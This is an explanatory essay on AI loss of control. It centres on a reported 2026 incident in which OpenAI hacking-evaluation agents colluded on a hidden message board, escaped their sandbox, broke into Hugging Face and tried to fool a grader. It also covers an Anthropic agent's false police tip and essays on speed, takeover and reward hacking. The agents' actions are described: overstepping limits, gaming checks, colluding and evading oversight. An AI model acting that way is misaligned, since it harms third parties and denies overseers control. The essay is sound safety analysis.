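In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into a practice program through a particular weakness. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and had put them in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet.

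The times below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal server |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to the evaluation and decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover the administrator access and take the server offline |
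| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop running, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
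| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to the evaluation |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

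### Why the agents attacked

Many of the tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the correct answer to any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected a grader to read their records and reject improperly obtained answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 cited getting information about the grader as a reason, and 89 cited finding solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI describes the aim more simply, as stealing solutions. METR's account fits the agents' reasoning better, although METR used AI to sort the reasons and had little time to check the results.

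OpenAI had never set up the grader that the agents were trying to fool, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part. But more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in. METR's search found at most six agents that considered reporting the misconduct to a person, and none that reported it.

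METR's investigators couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many ran to millions of tokens, and someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need 25 days to read four million tokens. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR's picture of those agents may therefore be too charitable.

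### Slow agents, large numbers

In the first three hours of the main message board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. Each agent posted only about once every eight minutes on average, but together they posted one message every nine seconds, which would have been too fast for a person to follow.

The attack itself looks similar. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 recorded events. Spread over 700 agents, that is only about 24 each in roughly two days. (This is a crude average, since some agents did far more than others and much of their work took place elsewhere.)

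The agents also helped one another. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would be useful to the rest. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent probably couldn't have reached, even running for a very long time. It is less sure how much the cooperation helped overall, because the agents also got into conflicts and never found a general way to fool the grader during the period METR studied.

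The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

### How long OpenAI took to notice

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came more than eight days after its agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warning signs that the company missed or didn't act on. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June staff responding to an alert found the board being used during the evaluation.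 According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't grasp its significance in early July.

Staff took another five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July to begin stopping the evaluation. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, on OpenAI's own systems and taken full control of one of its machines. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different model and regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

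Hugging Face detected the attack much sooner, within about two days, with help from AI that looked for unusual patterns in its security records. It also used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours, which it says would normally take days. Commercial models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". By 5 July, however, OpenAI's staff knew that agents in this evaluation had taken over an internal server. Few people could have predicted this particular attack, but that knowledge makes it harder to argue that nobody could have expected something like it.

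Hugging Face lost control of part of its own systems for about two days. OpenAI could have stopped the agents throughout, but for most of that time it didn't know that it needed to. The failed repair in early July was more worrying. Staff had found a problem, fixed the weakness they knew about and restarted the tests, but agents were back on the internet by just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI also took until 29 July, ten days after the alert, to shut down one last version from the same family of models. None of this meets the Singapore Consensus's stricter definition of loss of control, because people always had a clear way to regain control.

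### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam and seems to have done little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect it and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

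Anthropic disclosed this and other cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

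A single agent sent the false tip, and a person typing slowly could have done the same. It is also hard to call this a loss of control, because there was no continuing activity for anyone to stop. For two months, though, nobody corrected the false information, because the people who could have didn't know about it. One false form looks much like any other form, so it is less likely to be noticed than a sudden burst of activity, which might set off an alarm.

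### How often this happens

Incident reports describe cases that somebody noticed and decided to publish, so they can't show how common such cases are. Anthropic provided a rare exception in July, when the Hugging Face break-in prompted it to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet (Fortune, 2026). Six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, had affected real organisations, in three incidents (quoted in Willison, 2026).

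In those cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, Claude did have access, and it attacked real systems as if they were part of the exercise. These incidents suggest a different problem from the one at OpenAI, where agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions while it had internet access that the testers had given it on purpose.

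The rate of one in 23,500 comes only from Anthropic's tests and counts only the incidents that reviewers found, so it is not a good estimate for AI agents in general. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI launched 50,000, then 1.4% of them took part in the attack, which is more than 300 times Anthropic's rate.

Those 700 cases weren't independent either, because agents recruited one another and shared what they had found. If each agent has a small chance of discovering a way out and can then tell the others, a rate measured on isolated agents will badly understate the risk from a large group.

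The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' own investigations. Its work at OpenAI shows why independence is difficult. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove confidential information from the published report, and the two agreed that METR would answer only seven questions. METR also acknowledges that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators.

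### Speed, copies and delay

| Incident | Speed of each agent | Number of copies | Time before the company running the model noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Hours for each stage of an attack | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Hugging Face | About one message every eight minutes at first | About 700 in the attack | More than eight days |
| False police tip | Made no difference | One | Up to two months |

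In the Hugging Face case, slow detection seems to have mattered more than the agents' speed. The agents went from first obtaining confidential data to running commands on the company's servers in about eleven and a half hours. At a tenth of that speed, they would have taken just under five days, still well before OpenAI's alert. Hugging Face might have caught slower agents before they got that far, since it noticed the real attack within about two days. But slower agents would also have left fewer traces per day for its software to detect.

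Nobody can rerun the incident to find out. DeepMind could retrain AlphaStar under different speed limits, but METR couldn't even query the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the attack. A weaker model might have failed to find the previously unknown software flaws that these agents used, but weaker models can cause other trouble, as Haiku did with the police website.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company is judging its own system with hindsight. Under its new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. That rule could matter more than an earlier alert, because on 27 June staff had already traced suspicious activity to the evaluation and let it continue.

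## The argument that speed alone could cost people control

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, slow detection seems to have mattered more than the agents' speed. Some philosophers and AI researchers expect later systems to be so fast that even alert, well-organised supervisors would respond too late. Their argument requires only that AI systems be much quicker than people, not that they be wiser or hostile.

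### Thinking at a different pace

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a *speed superintelligence*, a system that can do what a human mind does, but much faster. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's example of a simulated human brain. At 10,000 times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom also imagines the slower of these minds watching a friend drop a teacup, which would seem to fall for several hours. (This is an exaggeration. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, which would feel like 75 minutes. There would still be time to order another cup.)

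Bostrom's book also describes a *collective superintelligence*, made of many smaller minds working together, and a *quality superintelligence*, which can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group, points out that a person who thought and acted ten times faster than normal could find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching together would be only a little quicker than one.

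The AI researcher Andrew Critch applies the idea to human survival. Transistors switch about ten million times as fast as brain cells fire, so Critch thinks digital minds might eventually run ten million times faster than people. They would then experience ten million years in each calendar year, and people would look as still to them as plants or rocks. To illustrate this, Critch shows listeners a slow-motion video in which people barely move. Critch had found that people who hear a story about one particular disaster think of a way to prevent it and stop worrying, but a large difference in speed would make nearly every disaster harder to prevent.

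People could also lose control without any disaster. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create* uses the analogy of a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the company's rate. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten 40-hour weeks. The newsletter Import AI explains that the staff can't wait that long for every signature, so they find well-meaning ways to work around the boss, who ends up with the title but very little influence.

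### Counting the actions before a halt

AI Impacts' version of the argument assumes that people need time to make choices that are better than random. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018), which calls the effect of faster computing *time compression*, uses control theory to explain why. For example, someone steering a boat has to respond faster than the boat changes direction. If they respond too slowly, they oversteer and the boat swings from side to side. If the boat turns faster still, they can lose control altogether. Only relative speed matters, so nothing changes if the boat and the person steering speed up equally.

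Nuclear missiles illustrate how much time matters when everything else stays the same. Sandberg notes that a missile would take about 30 minutes to travel between Moscow and Washington, just long enough for their leaders to talk by phone, but five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi.

For a group of AI agents, a simple formula gives the number of actions they take before somebody stops them:

actions before a halt = number of agents × actions per second × delay in seconds

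The delay in stopping AI agents includes the time it takes to notice the problem, decide what to do and make the halt take effect. Suppose 1,000 agents each act once every ten seconds, which is no faster than a person clicking a mouse. Together they take 100 actions a second, or 90,000 during a 15-minute delay. A single agent at the same pace would need a little over ten days to take as many actions, so a long delay can allow as much harm as a large number of agents.

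The formula assumes the number of agents stays constant. If 1,000 agents can copy themselves and their number doubles every three minutes, there will be 32,000 of them after 15 minutes, and they will have taken about 805,000 actions. Stopping them five minutes sooner would prevent about 70% of the actions, compared with a third if their number had stayed constant. A quick response is therefore much more valuable against agents that can multiply.

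Most of the 90,000 actions might be trivial, while a single one could be a missile launch, so counting actions doesn't measure harm. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in its definition of control. Under that definition, people have control only if they can intervene in time to change the outcome, which means they must be able to prevent any action that can't be undone.

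### A very large number of ordinary minds

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) argues that AI systems could overpower humanity even if each one were only about as capable as a person. The argument depends on the premise that training a model takes far more computing than running it. For a human-level system built around 2036, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained the system could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

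These numbers are guesses, and changing either assumption tenfold would change the result tenfold. But the conclusion doesn't depend on them very much. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, expresses doubt that such huge numbers are critical but still describes an AI takeover as plausible.

People could try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky thinks a large group of AI systems could probably avoid this by persuading or paying people to rent servers for them, or by appearing to do their assigned work while doing something else. This assumes that the copies work together against people. Karnofsky openly takes that for granted in order to ask who would win, so the argument is about what a hostile population of AI systems could do. The argument from speed does not need this assumption.

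### From fast transistors to fast thought

Critch's factor of ten million compares one transistor with one brain cell, but neither produces a thought by itself. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its weights for each token. Each weight takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so each token takes about 100 billion operations. A single circuit doing a billion operations a second would take more than a minute and a half to produce one token.

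The model writes 78.1 tokens a second because its chips do vast numbers of operations at the same time, but a chip running at a billion cycles a second still goes through about 13 million cycles for every token. A person speaking at 150 words a minute takes 0.4 seconds per word, and in that time even the fastest brain cells can fire only a few hundred times in a row. The brain gets much more done in each step, which offsets most of the transistor's speed advantage.

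A better estimate comes from how fast models write. In August 2026 the chip company Cerebras began running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second for some customers. Er (2026) says in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* that this is 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 and five times as fast as the quick version of Claude Opus 4.8. These ratios give the speeds of the two Claude models. The table assumes that four tokens make three words and that people speak at 150 words a minute, type at 75 and read at 250.

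| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Compared with speaking | Compared with typing | Compared with reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | About 68 | 3,100 | 20 times | 41 times | 12 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 3,500 | 23 times | 47 times | 14 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | About 150 | 6,750 | 45 times | 90 times | 27 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | Up to 750 | 33,750 | 225 times | 450 times | 135 times |

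These speeds are far closer to the forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, than to ten million times human speed or even Bostrom's 10,000. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei defines "powerful AI" partly as a model that takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, with millions of copies running at once. In the same essay, he also says that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people, and then imagines them taking ten "cognitive actions" for every human one. This wide range suggests nobody should rely on any one figure.

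Comparing writing speeds also exaggerates how much faster the models think. *Machine learning futures 6* (2016) points out that people compute far more than they can communicate, while computers can pass on results about as fast as they produce them. Someone can recognise a face, judge a tone of voice and cross a room without putting any of this into words. A reasoning model has to write out a lot before it acts, which is why GPT-6.1 Sol typically took six seconds to choose a move in a browser game.

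The fastest models are usually not the most capable. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which ranks more than 250 models, Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 have the fastest output, but Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 lead on intelligence. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, GPT-6 Luna has the shortest time for whole tasks, 0.6 minutes, when set to do only a little reasoning. A stronger model that reasons for longer loses some speed.

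Models could still become far faster. Sandberg estimated in 2018 that computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly than ordinary matter allows. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps billions of times faster. But this is a claim about what is physically possible, and developers may prefer to use better hardware for larger models or more copies.

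A less extreme speed advantage is still a reason to worry about control. A supervisor has to read what an agent writes, and at 750 tokens a second, one agent writes as fast as 135 people can read. At 100 times human speed, a system could do 25 hours of human work in the 15 minutes its supervisors take to respond. Today's models already write too much for people to check in full, though none comes close to fitting Critch's comparison of people to rocks.

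### Slow steps, and who removes them

A fast mind still has to wait for slow events. *Amdahl's law*, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, gives the effect on the whole process. If a share p of the work can run s times faster and the rest can't speed up, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A 100-day project might consist of 90 days of analysis and ten days of waiting for an experiment. Making the analysis a thousand times faster would cut it to about two hours, but the project would still take just over ten days, so it would be only 9.9 times faster. Even instant analysis would make the project only ten times faster.

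Much of the physical world is slow in this way. Sandberg notes that large machines respond slowly and that signals can't travel faster than light. Moving things faster also takes more energy, and a robot arm moving at 100 times its usual speed would have 10,000 times the kinetic energy. Amodei accepts that powerful AI may be limited by "the response time of the physical world". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on institutions, and argued in 2025 that AI can transform an economy only as fast as people and organisations change how they work, which they expect to take decades.

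This objection is convincing against the idea that a year could produce ten million years' worth of progress. But the share of slow steps can change. An AI system might replace an experiment with a simulation, or run 50 experiments at once. If it could speed up 99% of the project instead of 90%, a thousandfold gain on that part would make the whole project 91 times faster. Amdahl's law also limits how quickly an AI system could build a factory, but some harmful processes, such as copying stolen passwords or trading shares, have hardly any slow steps, so the law offers little protection against them.

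The slow step is also often human approval. Suppose a job takes nine hours of work and one hour of human review. If AI does the work a thousand times faster, the work takes about 32 seconds and review takes up 99% of the time. A company that skipped the review would finish about 112 times faster. When people did the work, skipping review would have saved only a tenth of the time.

Amdahl's law therefore both limits and supports the argument from speed. Sandberg observes that faster military drones make the pilot the slowest part of the system, even though taking moral responsibility for a strike takes time. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that people give control away to AI, one delegation at a time, rather than having it taken from them. The review example shows why people might do this without bad intentions.

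### Faster defenders

Better AI also helps people find and fix problems, which AI Impacts lists among the main counterarguments. Sandberg's point about relative speed supports this, since a controller that speeds up along with the system it controls does not fall behind. Hugging Face, for instance, used AI to detect and reconstruct the attack on its servers.

But Amdahl's law applies to defenders too. Suppose an attack run entirely by software takes 12 hours and the defence takes 48, with software doing 36 hours of the defence and people spending the other 12 deciding what to do. If AI makes all the software ten times faster, the attack takes 1.2 hours and the defence takes 15.6. The defence used to take four times as long as the attack, and now it takes 13 times as long. The defenders can keep up only if they decide faster or let software decide for them.

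*SoK* (2026), a review of AI security risks to critical infrastructure, uses the term "speed-oversight gap" for the period in which a system can act before people can monitor or approve what it does. Using another AI system to fill the gap creates a different problem, because an automated guard may share an attacker's blind spots and be of little use even if it is fast. When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the Hugging Face attackers, the model often adopted their point of view.

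Early detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it, as when OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the alert in June. The counterargument is strong for problems that a computer can recognise and fix by itself, such as a known type of malware, and weaker when a person has to judge whether unusual behaviour is acceptable.

### Deciding in advance

People already rely on machines that act too fast for them to intervene. A car's airbag system determines within 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash whether to inflate the airbag, and Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them. Few people would call either a loss of control, because engineers chose the response beforehand. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* raises a similar objection to the fear of superior AI in general, which is that people don't usually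 become powerless by owning software far better than they are at something.

Organisations work the same way. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a large chain store. An employee can react at once, even though the company as a whole is slow, because the company worked out its procedures long before the theft. Trading halts are another example. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, people wrote those rules while calm so that nobody has to decide in a panic.

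But a rule made in advance has to identify the right event. Sandberg warns that a circuit breaker can create a false sense of security by stopping the events its designers described and letting others through. An airbag's designers had to recognise only one kind of event, whereas an agent with a web browser and a programming language can do things its designers never thought of. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a controller too slow to react has to act on predictions, and that people may be bad at predicting what a complex, fast AI system will do.

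Limits on what an agent may do are more robust, because they don't require anyone to predict what will go wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends restricting what a system can do without further authorisation and directing people's attention to the decisions with the greatest potential impact. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents in the earlier example can take only ten actions outside its own workspace before it needs someone to renew its permission. Together they can take at most 10,000 such actions, however fast they work and whether the delay is 15 minutes or eight days. This assumes the agents can't get around the limit or create copies with fresh permissions.

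Another option is to slow the system down. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests that it may be necessary to reduce the speed or scope of a system's decisions to match what its supervisors can manage. Sandberg gives delays on stock exchanges as an example of a speed limit that authorities could impose. A company has a reason not to do this alone, because its competitors would finish first. Frequent approvals also wear people down. Supervisors of a machine that is almost always right gradually stop paying attention, and they could end up approving its requests without thinking.

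Setting limits in advance is still the best answer to the argument from speed, because it shows that people don't have to be as fast as a machine to control it. Whether they stay in control depends on how well the limits hold against a capable agent, and on whether companies keep them when removing them would save money.

### New systems that arrive before anyone has checked the old ones

AI Impacts' version of the argument covers AI systems that act quickly and also the rapid development of new AI systems, other technologies and society. Even a slow, perfectly supervised model could become obsolete before anyone understood it.

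Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. If a company finishes a new model every two months and its one team of checkers needs three months for each, after a year it will have built six models and checked four. If AI then halves the building time while checking takes as long as before, the company will build 12 models the next year and still check only four. A second team would help, but some problems show up only after months of use, and extra staff can't shorten that wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore regard building faster than anyone can check as a choice companies make rather than an unavoidable result of the science.

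The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, argues that if very capable systems appear soon after the first serious incident, researchers and governments will have little time to learn from it. The Hugging Face incident was a warning, and its value depends partly on how much time passes before agents can do something much worse.

The case is weaker for technology and society in general. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear whether AI will speed up progress much more than earlier technologies did. It also concedes that the same reasoning would justify concern about many technologies, so the argument may not be a good guide to which ones are dangerous. Someone in the nineteenth century could have made a similar case against the telegraph.

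### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts, and companies could settle some of them fairly cheaply. The time people take to stop a system is the easiest to measure. A company could release a harmless test program that behaves like a group of rogue agents, without telling the staff on duty, and count what it does before someone stops it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that nobody should trust a power to stop a system until someone has used or tested that power. Repeating such drills with each new generation of models would show whether supervisors are keeping up.

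If companies logged how much of each project's time went to computing, physical work and waiting for approval, outsiders could calculate the p in Amdahl's law instead of guessing it. They could also see whether companies were cutting human review as the rest of the work got faster.

Researchers could compare attack with defence by giving both sides the same new model and timing them, then repeating the exercise with the model's successor. The gap between their times might shrink, which would support those who expect AI to protect itself against AI, or it might widen, as in the example where people still had to make the decisions. One exercise couldn't establish a trend, and results from a test network might not apply to a hospital or a power grid.

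Other disagreements would remain even with perfect measurements. AI Impacts' final premise is that a future without continuing human involvement would probably be bad, but AI Impacts also lists the objection that deliberate steering may never have played a large part in civilisation's survival. People also differ over how much evidence they should demand before taking an unprecedented catastrophe seriously. Someone who sets a rule and watches a machine follow it a million times has control in one sense but makes none of the million decisions, and no experiment can determine whether that is enough control.

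## Whether superiority on trained tasks says anything about general systems

Stockfish can beat any human chess player, but people don't worry that it will stop them from switching it off. It was trained to evaluate chess positions, which contain nothing that corresponds to a power switch or a programmer. A system that people could not stop would probably need to act in many settings, know that it is an AI system that people might stop, and have a goal that lasts beyond its current task. Even a very strong chess program meets none of these conditions, so its victories are not direct evidence of danger.

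Narrow systems could still contribute indirectly to the risk of losing control. Developers might use similar training methods to build systems that work independently for long periods, or a general agent might use narrow systems as tools. People might also hand over most of their decisions to AI systems, even if no system had aims of its own.

### Training on longer and broader work

Trained systems have overtaken the best people at Go and Stratego, flown a drone faster than world champions and proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Language models were already better than people at predicting the next token when they were small and could not yet write well. In each case, developers could score the system's attempts and give it far more practice than a person could get. If the same kind of training works for tasks that take months of independent work, general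 agents may eventually exceed people at those too.

That argument relies on a list of successes, and such lists leave out failures. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of another success, after s successes in n tries, as (s + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes in 20 tries, the estimate is 95%. If developers had also failed at 30 other tasks and not reported it, the estimate would be 40%. The rule treats all tasks as equally hard, which they aren't, but it shows how much unreported failures could change the estimate.

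Many failures have been temporary, though. Sony's robot lost to table tennis professionals in April 2025 but was beating some of them within a year. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then succeeded three months later with Alpöge's guidance. The missing failures therefore cast more doubt on how soon AI will exceed people at a particular task than on the overall trend.

How well a computer can score the work is a more useful guide to what comes next:

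| Work | Possible score | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | Who won | Weaknesses that normal opponents never exploit |
| Writing a formal proof | Whether Lean accepts every step | Whether the theorem is the intended one |
| Programming | Whether the code passes its tests | Whether the project's maintainers would accept it |
| Writing a professional report | An expert's judgement | Errors the expert doesn't notice |
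| Running a company for a year | Profit | Luck, and harm that appears later |

The scores near the bottom are also slow and expensive to produce, and training uses a great many scores. In the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert puts the current scale of reinforcement learning at about a million *environments*, or practice settings. One recent model, Beam, made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. If an expert had spent 109 minutes assessing each one, as in GDPval, the work would have taken about 182 million hours, or a year of full-time work for 91,000 people. Developers therefore rely on automatic scores, which can be wrong, for nearly all of this training.

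For *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained language models on four small games, each with a deliberate loophole, such as a misleading measure of success or a way to tamper with the reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Training on a badly scored task can therefore make a system excellent at scoring well without making it good at the intended task.

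Developers don't need a perfect way to score a year of independent work if skills from shorter tasks carry over to it. The evidence that they do is mixed. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.0 was slightly more efficient than the experts when it could see how its solutions scored, and about half as efficient when it couldn't. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. Such results can go out of date within months, but they count against assuming that success on reliably scored tasks already extends to whole research programmes.

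Extrapolating from trained tasks is convincing for long programming and mathematical projects, which developers can divide into parts that a computer can check, but much less convincing for managing a company or negotiating a treaty.

### General agents with narrow tools

A general agent can win at chess without being good at it by sending each position to Stockfish and playing the move it returns. Similarly, a slow model can write a fast controller to act for it. Each new narrow system that exceeds people may therefore add to what a general agent can do, if the agent has access to it.

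The agent also takes on the tool's weaknesses. If it played Go by copying KataGo, it would lose to the same encircling trick. The agent also has to recognise which tool suits a problem and notice when the answer is wrong, which can be hard if the tool is better than the agent at the task. For much of what people do, such as calming an angry customer, no tool comparable to Stockfish exists.

People, rather than a general agent, could choose which tools to combine in this way. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that a large collection of specialised AI services could do everything people expect from a general superintelligence. To develop a drug, a company might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict side effects and a third to plan trials. Each would have a limited task and budget and would stop when it finished. Other services would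 develop new ones as people needed them. The collection could be extremely capable without any part of it having long-term plans for the world.

The writer Gwern Branwen had already given reasons to doubt that people would settle for this, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act, so a company whose system acts by itself will work faster and more cheaply. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem, and these choices help it learn.

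Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialised AI systems because they think these perform better. They cite the *no free lunch theorem*, by which no learning method is best when results are averaged over all possible problems. They argue that, with limited energy and computing, a system that specialises in a few tasks will outperform one that divides those resources among many. Training a network on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them, an effect known as negative transfer. In their view, tasks as different as predicting how proteins fold and folding laundry should be handled by separate systems.

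The theorem only weakly supports this conclusion, because it covers every possible problem, including vast numbers with no pattern to learn, while the jobs people care about have a lot in common. Most office work, for example, requires reading instructions and noticing mistakes, so practice at one job can help with another. A general model can also be a collection of specialists, since, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge, a large model can send each question to a specialised part of its own network.

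They propose replacing AGI as the field's goal with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, meaning a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure such a system by how quickly it learns. This goal avoids the argument over whether human intelligence is general. But a system that could quickly learn to outdo people at persuasion, hacking and running a business would be at least as hard to control as AGI, even if it had to learn each skill separately.

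Some developers now train specialist models first and use them to build a general one. In the method Lambert describes, they train a separate "teacher" for each field, then train a single "student" to learn from all of them. The student is the general model that customers get. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra use this method and, according to the lecture, so do the latest GPT models.

So far, the market looks more like Gwern's prediction than Drexler's. Drexler's advice can still be useful, because a company can give a general model one limited job at a time. A model that translates a single contract, with no internet access and no memory of the job afterwards, works much like one of Drexler's services. It is probably less convenient than an agent that can read the company's email and act on it, so the company would face the sort of commercial pressure Gwern described.

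### Handing over decisions

AI Impacts sets out the argument from delegation in five steps:

1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore give most decisions to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will often be able to take other decisions that nobody meant to give them, by manipulating the situation.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
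5. A future that people don't control will be bad by human standards.

Unlike the other arguments, this one would mostly hold even if every system were narrow. One system might set prices, another choose job applicants and another invest pensions, and none would need information about the others. Only the argument's third step seems to require systems that understand their situation and have aims beyond their task.

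The fourth step moves too quickly from making decisions to having control. A passenger in a self-driving car makes one decision, where to go, while the car makes thousands about steering and braking. The passenger still controls the journey if the car goes to the right place and stops on request. Control depends less on how many decisions people make than on whether they set the aim, can tell when something is going wrong, and can take the decisions back.

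Taking back work that has been given to AI systems can become harder with time. Suppose a company gives its accounting to an AI system, stops training accountants and loses a tenth of its remaining accountants each year. It has 35% of them left after ten years and 12% after 20. The company could have reversed its decision fairly easily in the first year, but after 20 years it would have few people who could do the work or recognise that the system was doing it badly.

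The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, compares people to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can hold interviews and work trials but can't easily distinguish an honest candidate from one who is good at seeming honest. The analogy separates competence from trustworthiness. A work trial can show that a candidate is excellent at the job, just as a match or benchmark can show that an AI system is excellent at a task, but the child also needs to know what the candidate will do once in charge.

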